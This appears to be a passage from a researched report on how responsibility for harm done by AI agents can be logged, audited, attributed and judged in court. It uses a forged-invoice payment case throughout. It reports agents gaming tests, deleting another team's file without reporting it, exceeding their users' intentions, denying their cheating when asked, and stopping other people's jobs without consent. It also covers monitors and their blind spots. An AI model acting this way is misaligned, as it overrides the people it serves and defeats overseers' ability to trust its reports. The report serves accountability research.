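| 2 | Instruction from the bookkeeper: clear the month's invoices | Nobody, unless the firm's rules forbade such a broad instruction |
| 3 | Tool call: open the invoice from "Hartmann Ltd" for €200,000; digital fingerprint of the file | Nobody yet, but it establishes which document the agent read |
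| 4 | Tool call: compare bank details with earlier invoices. Result: new supplier, comparison skipped | The agent software company, whose code didn't recognise "Hartmann Limited" |
| 5 | Hand-off to the fraud-checking agent: supplier's name and amount, no account number | The agent software company, which decided what to pass on |
| 6 | Reply from the fraud-checking agent: low risk, account not checked | The fraud-checking agent's developer, if it had promised to check accounts |
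| 7 | Model output: account not verified, proceed with payment; model version | The model developer, if the model disregarded a warning, or the host, if it ran the wrong version |
| 8 | Approval: none requested | The accounting firm, whose settings allowed this |
| 9 | Tool call: pay €200,000; bank's reference number | Nobody new, but the bank's own log can confirm the payment |

Entry 8 is easy to leave out because it records that no approval took place. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether nobody approved the payment or somebody did and the software failed to record it.

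Entry 4 is the best evidence against the agent software company, which wrote the code that produces the log. Without this entry, the accounting firm would look like the main culprit.

Even the full log doesn't establish whose failure was decisive, which is a separate and difficult problem.

### When a log is good enough

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties an agent system needs before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on what it did, and gives two measures for each.

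| Property | What it lets an auditor establish | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details recorded for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and hand-offs | Share of phases recorded; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent broke a rule | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
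| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind the action | Share of actions with a complete chain from user to tool; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time and computing power needed to verify it |

Suppose the accounting firm has a rule that a person must approve any payment above €10,000 to a new account. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know the amount, whether the account was new, and whether a person approved the payment. If the log doesn't record whether accounts are new, she can't tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, and prove that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable however many events the log contains. A log with eight of the nine entries above would be 89% complete, but the auditor couldn't use it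 to check this rule if entry 8 were missing.

This kind of checking works only for rules that a machine can apply, which excludes "Pay only genuine invoices".

At level 0 of evidence integrity, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) links each entry to the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

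Nian and colleagues support their framework with evidence from three of their own tools. They scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the problems involved agent tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They take this as a sign that public agents are badly prepared for audits, since nobody can trust the records of a system that is easy to subvert. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure the quality of the projects' logs.

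The second tool, Aegis, sits between an agent and its tools and allows each action, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It also produced a signed log. The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which is negligible when a language model takes seconds to respond.

This is good evidence that logging doesn't have to slow agents down. It is weaker evidence of security, because a tool that let through 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 random ones in a row. Aegis also more reliably records which agent made a call than who delegated the task to that agent.

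The remaining tool hides a statistical signal in agents' text, which can partly show which agent wrote what when the logs are missing. It can't check whether agents followed rules or repair altered records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and they don't say what score on each measure is high enough. For now, their framework is most useful as a list of questions to ask before buying an agent.

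### Who keeps the log

International experts from companies, governments and universities, who met in Singapore in May 2026, agreed that agent developers should build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Under their proposal, deployers should adapt the logging to their own circumstances, protect the logs from tampering, and use alerts to respond to incidents. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the records coherent across companies.

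In the payment case, the agent software company would have to make sure that entry 4 exists, and the accounting firm would have to keep it safe. This division matches what each company can control, but it makes the deployer responsible for protecting evidence that may be used against it. It also gives no logging duty to the company that hosts the model, a gap that the AI Act has too.

### Who checks the log

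Even a complete log may be of little use if the wrong people control or check it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
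| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The companies that run the agent or hold its logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud service | A provider that recorded something false in the first place |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI components | Only someone who can break the secure hardware |

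An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness to exploit. For example, an audit gets a 0 if the regulator's auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events.

The scale for evidence is stricter than Nian and colleagues' levels. A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the accounting firm holds the signing key, it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again, unless an outsider keeps a copy of the log's fingerprints.

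A secure record can also be incomplete. If the agent read only the first page of an invoice, even a perfectly protected log is evidence only about that page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a separate statement of what it covers.

Sharing a model matters because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If the payment agent took the forged invoice for genuine, a second agent running the same model probably would too. To estimate how many independent opinions a group of auditors is worth, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics:

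n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent auditors whose average verdict would vary by chance as much as this group's does. Nine auditors are equivalent to nine independent ones if ρ is 0, to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and to one if ρ is 1.

| Auditors | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
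|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Auditors with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two independent ones, however many there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a similar correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so auditors of agents may do better or worse.

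The formula doesn't give the chance that every auditor misses the same fault. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. The share of faults that all nine auditors miss could be about 4.6% or about 0.9%, depending on why their errors coincide. Two fully independent auditors would both miss the same 1% of faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders. One of the faults they consider is a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, much like the payment case. In one version, an internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family recheck the work using ordinary provider logs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of these misses come from causes the two agents share, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. The second agent then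 catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, so the team reports 5.9% of the faults the first one missed.

The 5.9% comes from a model with declared parameters, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their study is "not an empirical measurement". The figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the shared causes and the reporting rate. It also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so quoting it as the success rate of internal audits would be misleading.

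Comparing different kinds of audit is more informative than any single figure. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 8.9% of the type of fault it handles worst. An internal team with a different model and well-protected records reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about what the different model catches. The ordering seems plausible, and it is a reason to consider which model an auditor uses as well as who pays her. Under New York City's hiring law, an auditor's independence depends only on her ties to the company.

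For some faults, the best auditor is an ordinary program rather than an AI. A program that compares account numbers with a list of verified suppliers doesn't use the same model as the payment agent, and a convincing letterhead can't affect its result. But it would detect only the faults it was written to check for.

### Testing agents for cheating

A log shows what an agent did on one occasion, so testers have to run an agent many times to estimate how often it misbehaves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one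 case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates among the 20 models tested ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so a model's developer alone is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

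Figures like these make the choice of model easier to judge. If an agent software company picks a model that cheats in half its test runs, a customer can reasonably ask why. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

The test would not have predicted the €200,000 loss, because an agent that accepts a forged invoice is being deceived rather than cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that minor cheating is a warning of misbehaviour in more serious settings. Research by Anthropic, mentioned by InternetUA, gives this some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on 4.1% of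 an accounting firm's invoices.

### Privacy and cost

The payment agent's log raises the same privacy problem as the host's monitoring, because it contains clients' financial details. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Some hosts therefore offer services that don't keep logs, or delete them quickly. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's service kept logs for 72 hours, far less time than a genuine supplier might take to complain about an unpaid invoice.

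Chan and colleagues propose limiting what each party can see. A regulator might normally get only totals, and researchers might get records without names. An investigator could see identifiable records if she showed a compelling need, perhaps with a third party's approval. The client could see the nine entries about her own invoice without seeing entries about other clients.

Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. For example, the accounting firm could log a hash of an invoice instead of a copy. Anyone who later produced the invoice could prove that it was the one the agent read, but the hash would be of little use if every copy had disappeared. Nian and colleagues admit they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Privacy is therefore a good reason to restrict access to logs and to record less about harmless tasks,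 but a weak one for keeping no record of a large payment.

The other practical objection is that monitoring takes computing and staff time. The computing time looks small, since Aegis takes 8.3 milliseconds per action. Staff time matters more. If a monitor wrongly held 1.2% of harmless payments, a bookkeeper who spent five minutes on each would need an hour to clear the 12 held in every 1,000. That hour is worthwhile to protect against losing €200,000, but it may not be for an agent that books restaurant tables.

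The best-protected evidence is harder to get because it requires secure hardware or mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that such proof isn't ready for the largest models. A small accounting firm could more realistically have an outside company keep the fingerprints of its log.

### Agents that explain themselves

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what it would take for an agent to answer for its own conduct, rather than only appear in other people's records. They divide accountability into an account, questions and a judgment, much as Bovens does.

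In a fictional example, robots help after an earthquake and one delivers urgent supplies hours late. When a human operator asks why, the robot answers that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it hadn't requested a new map. Its rules allowed that only if the old map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour.

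The operator also orders more mapping flights and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them. A few days later several drones stop working. The first inquiry had exposed a bad rule with the help of the robots' accounts. A second inquiry, using the same process, finds that the operator made a mistake by not consulting a technician.

To take part in such an inquiry, the payment agent would have to record what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened next. Sending the client the whole record would overwhelm her, so Cranefield and Oren suggest an agent could start with a summary and add detail as she asks questions. How to choose the right summary is still an open problem.

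These accounts aren't always reliable. The earthquake robot can report the rule it followed because its designers gave it explicit rules, but a language model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and the model may also conceal what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated in British government tests of cyber skills, and that most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent's denial isn't enough to rule out misconduct.

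The best reply is to treat the agent's account as possibly deceptive and compare it with records the agent can't edit. In the British tests, the AI Security Institute had a separate model read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The institute warns that this monitor may miss some cheating, so the institute's figures are lower bounds. An agent's explanation can still be useful within these limits. If the payment agent says it compared the bank details, an investigator can see from entry 4 that it didn't.

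The judgment phase is harder to apply to an agent. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies people expect when something goes wrong: putting it right, compensating the victim, punishing whoever is responsible, and preventing a repeat. The payment agent might help put things right by asking the bank to recall the transfer, but the companies behind it are responsible for compensation and prevention.

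Punishing an agent only makes sense if it has something to lose. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. This could work for an agent designed to maximise a score or protect a budget. But a penalty won't change the later behaviour of a payment agent that keeps no memory between tasks, unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. An agent penalised in training whenever it admits a mistake may also learn to stop admitting mistakes. Cranefield and Oren leave the choice of sanctions as a research problem.

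The closest existing equivalent is to take away the agent's access to the bank. This protects other clients, but the burden falls on the accounting firm, which has to pay its clients' bills by hand again. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, where an institution must answer questions, and "hard" accountability, where others can also impose sanctions or require compensation. An agent that gives truthful, checkable answers could meet the soft standard, but the hard standard still requires a person or company that can pay and has a reason to avoid paying again.

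## Experiments on tracing faults and assigning blame

Even with the complete nine-entry log of the forged invoice, an investigator has to decide which entry caused the loss. This decision matters to the client because different entries implicate different companies. Researchers have tested how well language models perform this task, known as failure attribution, on logs of failed agent runs.

### Finding the agent and the step

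*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 runs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question that required, for example, searching the web. An algorithm had assembled most of the teams. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run they named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it made the "decisive error", and the reason. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualified, the experts chose the earliest. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

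Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o try three ways of finding the same agent and step. They also gave it the correct answer to the original question, which makes the task resemble a dispute in which everyone agrees that the agent should not have paid. In the table, the first figure is for the algorithm's teams and the second is for Magentic-One.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
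| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |
| Read the whole log at once | 54.3% / 55.2% | 12.5% / 5.3% |
| Read step by step, stop at the first mistake | 35.2% / 34.5% | 25.5% / 7.0% |
| Choose the half with the mistake, then repeat | 44.1% / 51.7% | 24.0% / 6.9% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent at fault, but on the teams built by the algorithm it found the faulty step less often than guessing did. All three methods almost never found the faulty step in the longest Magentic-One logs (93 to 130 steps).

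The agent at fault is easier to identify than the faulty step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that one agent may act many times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the payment case, naming the agent is nearly useless because the payment agent took most of the steps, and the investigator needs to know whether the fault lay in the skipped comparison of bank details, the incomplete hand-off to the fraud-checking agent, or the model's decision to proceed.

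### Better scores, and what they measure

Accuracy has improved a lot since then. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the best published step accuracy on Who&When as 52% for the algorithm's teams and 28% for Magentic-One. By comparison, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the algorithm's teams, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time on Magentic-One. The best tools clearly get useful information from the logs, but they still name the wrong step in about half of the easier cases.

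With longer logs, it can help to prompt a model to keep searching. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, compared with 2,400 for the algorithm's teams in Who&When. Claude Opus 4.8 often settled on a plausible cause before reading enough. Repeatedly prompting it to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised its F1 score (which combines the share of its findings that are correct with the share of faults it finds) from 0.471 to 0.608. On the short Who&When logs, the same prompting reduced GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. The model had already read nearly everything, so further questions mostly pushed it to abandon correct answers. On short logs, an investigator who keeps asking an AI assistant whether it is sure may therefore make its answer worse.

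Some of the highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This gives each label a good causal basis. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the dataset's single-agent runs as nearly saturated.

But inserted errors can leave traces that real errors don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text-based systems in the dataset that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier that scored each step on its own found 95–100% of the errors. In one system, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

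They also studied a dataset that mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. A classifier that looked only at the words of the current step found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Disputes are about natural failures, so a company selling an attribution tool should report the tool's accuracy on those separately.

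### Which step counts as the cause

Accuracy also depends on a definition of cause that a court need not accept. Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting one mistake and then having every later step go right. This favours the earliest mistake, since most mistakes would do no harm if everyone acted perfectly afterwards. Under this definition, the cause in the payment log would probably be the skipped comparison of bank details, which implicates the agent software company.

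Naagarajan and Streif instead look for the earliest action after which the agent can no longer reach its goal. If the bank can't recall the money, that action is the payment. Both definitions are reasonable, but they pick out different entries in the same log. Neither can pick out the approval step that the accounting firm left switched off, because that was a setting and not an action by the agent, so the firm could be largely at fault and never be identified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to treat as the cause, and recommends that a named person make any decision that assigns responsibility to an organisation.

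Many failures have no single decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could verify a decisive action in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. The labels for those runs mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end, so on three sets of such runs a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67–96% of the time without using the content of the run. The share of verifiable failures ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and tasks they studied, so the 11.1% figure is weak evidence about payment agents.

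Other researchers question whether to look for a single cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures often come from several compounding errors, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one run can have several valid explanations.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a step more directly, by rerunning it many times and measuring how much the outcome changes. Suppose an investigator reruns the payment agent's final decision 100 times with the same information. If the agent pays 95 times, the decision was typical of that model in that situation, and she should look at what the agent was told and allowed to do. If it pays only 5 times, the decision was unusual, and the step itself deserves more attention. For steps that interact, the method uses Shapley values, which, unlike degrees of responsibility, divide an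 effect into shares that add up to the whole. This looks more useful for apportionment than naming one step. But the method's validation has so far relied on synthetic failures with known causes, and the method needs a working copy of the model and tools as they were at the time of the failure.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Some harm happens because no agent takes a step that somebody should have taken. People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than one agent running the same model, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

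In the main task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even software with no false alarms would have cost about $1,445 per patient if it caught 95% of cases, and the agents had to choose between the goals. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

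With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A customer therefore can't use a developer's safety tests on a single agent to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

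The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
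| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

One of the coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. This is a concern for companies that rely on a second agent to check the first.

To find out how much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. After they adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage on sepsis fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, a reduction of 84%. On news it fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis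 results but a weak one for the news results.

The evidence that the arrangements work is stronger than the evidence for why they work, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but could only observe the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence. The sepsis score does not penalise unnecessary treatment, so software that treated everyone would get full marks.

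An assessor should therefore ask who divided up the work and whether anyone was responsible for the whole. In the payment case, the assessor would put these questions to the agent software company. A missing end-to-end test leaves no faulty step in the log for an attribution tool to find.

### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that, unlike the sepsis team, did not share a task. Each served a different person but drew on the same resource. The study compared one agent acting for everyone with a group of agents that could message each other. The percentages below are for Claude Opus 5.

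| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
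| Friends sharing a food order or booking | One person's explicit request honoured | About twice the rate of separate agents | – |

The failures had different causes. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, fewer of their agents did anything. Adding an agent that told the others to put the most valuable work first helped considerably. In the clinic, stricter instructions to book the patient raised the success rate to 95.3%.

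Giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference to the shared orders. Of the failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% met the request when rerun unchanged and 47.4% did with one agent in control. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73.1%. Across the four models tested, the request had reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had it in view at checkout in only 47–67%. A log that records only when a message was sent would therefore make the agent appear to have ignored a request it may not have read.

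The operator of the shared platform could impose that check, even if it built none of the agents. An inquiry that follows each agent's value chain could easily miss this operator.

Group results can also hide harm to individuals. In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. A researcher who lost results this way would have good reason to complain, even though the group did well. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

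### Whom people blame

Even when an inquiry establishes what happened, people may not divide blame in proportion to fault. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people reduced the machine's share of the blame.

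Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and thus the manufacturers. He suggested that safety regulation might have to correct for this. "Absolve" seems too strong, since the finding was that people reduced the machine's blame, and the step from the car to its manufacturer is an inference. The payment case also involves four companies instead of two drivers, so the crash experiment can't show how people would divide blame between the model developer and the agent software company.

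*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a related pattern in real accidents, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column about Elish's work, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

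The crash experiment supports only part of this idea. Participants blamed the machine less when a human had also made a mistake, but they didn't automatically blame the nearest human when the machine alone was at fault. The human drivers they blamed had made a real mistake, whereas Elish is concerned with people who had little chance to prevent the harm. Her evidence comes from selected accidents and the media coverage of them, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often.

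An approval step at the accounting firm could affect blame as well as safety. If the agent pays the forged invoice on its own, the experiment suggests people will mainly blame the agent. If a bookkeeper approves the invoice after the agent has wrongly cleared it, both have made a mistake, and people may shift blame from the agent to her. She would most closely fit Elish's description if she had 200 payments to approve that afternoon and no way to check the bank details.

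### From experiments to disputes

Each kind of experiment treats as settled something that would be open in a dispute. The attribution tests assume that the log is genuine and that the definition of cause is already settled. In court, the agent software company's expert could choose a definition that identifies the payment as the cause, while the accounting firm's expert could choose one that identifies the skipped comparison. An attribution tool is useful for choosing which log entries to read first, but its output is weak evidence of fault.

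The team experiments are better evidence about prevention because the researchers changed one arrangement at a time and measured the result. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals they had made impossible to reconcile, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own product before relying on a safety lead.

The crash experiment is the weakest evidence of how a real jury would decide, because its participants read a short description in which the facts are certain. Jurors hear contested evidence about companies, receive legal instructions and deliberate with each other, any of which could strengthen or weaken the leniency towards machines. A mock trial using the nine-entry log, with a bookkeeper's approval added for half the juries, would test the payment case much more directly.

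Preventing harm can also conflict with assigning blame fairly. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment could test the whole system and rewrite any part of it. If an accounting firm gives a bookkeeper the same title but no power to stop payments or change the agent's settings, it has mainly chosen whom to blame.

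## How courts have divided responsibility

Courts have to decide disputes on whatever records the parties produce, even if nobody logged the step that mattered. They have ruled in cases about an airline's chatbot, Google's search summaries, hiring software, a companion chatbot, a shopping agent and a car. Together, these cases cover most of the roles in the AI value chain. Some cases ended in an order to pay, while others have only survived an early hearing.

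### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because it didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule.

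In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers understood Air Canada to suggest that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument without relying on a statute like California's AB 316, which now bars a similar defence.

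The main evidence was Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee had also admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal's own figures actually add up to $670.88 in damages.)

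Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although he had no evidence about how it tested the chatbot. In practice, the wrong answer was nearly enough to establish a lack of care. He also didn't need to know who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, the airline would have to pursue that supplier separately.

Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but the relationship between a company and its customer created a duty of care, and the accounting firm's relationship with its client probably would too. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be easy to apply to almost any business that lets a chatbot answer its customers.

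### Google's search summaries

In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for some searches. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words.

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for unlawful content on other people's pages only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. A company that publishes its own false statement has no such protection. Google also develops the model, runs the service and presents the summary under its own name, so it can't easily shift responsibility to another company.

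On this reasoning, a claimant needs the text of the summary and proof that it is false, but doesn't need to know why the model got it wrong. She would be wise to save a copy, as Moffatt did, because the same search may produce a different summary the next day.

The ruling may not last. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported two days later that Google would appeal. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that courts have still issued few rulings on generative AI, so each one looks more important than it may turn out to be.

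### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform since 2017 without getting any. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person read his application. He sued Workday, the vendor, rather than the employers that deployed its software.

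In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Mobley relies on federal discrimination laws that cover employers and define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. "Agent" here is a legal term for a person or company that acts on another's behalf, not for autonomous software, and the alleged agent is Workday. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

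Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers that use it don't know. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend any. If the vendor weren't covered either, nobody would be liable. Lin held that the law's reference to agents exists to close this gap. This kind of responsibility gap arises because the company that knows about the problem isn't the one that formally makes the decision, and it can arise even when the tool behaves predictably.

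Lin's order did not decide whether Workday was at fault, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they make a plausible claim. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She let him proceed with the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

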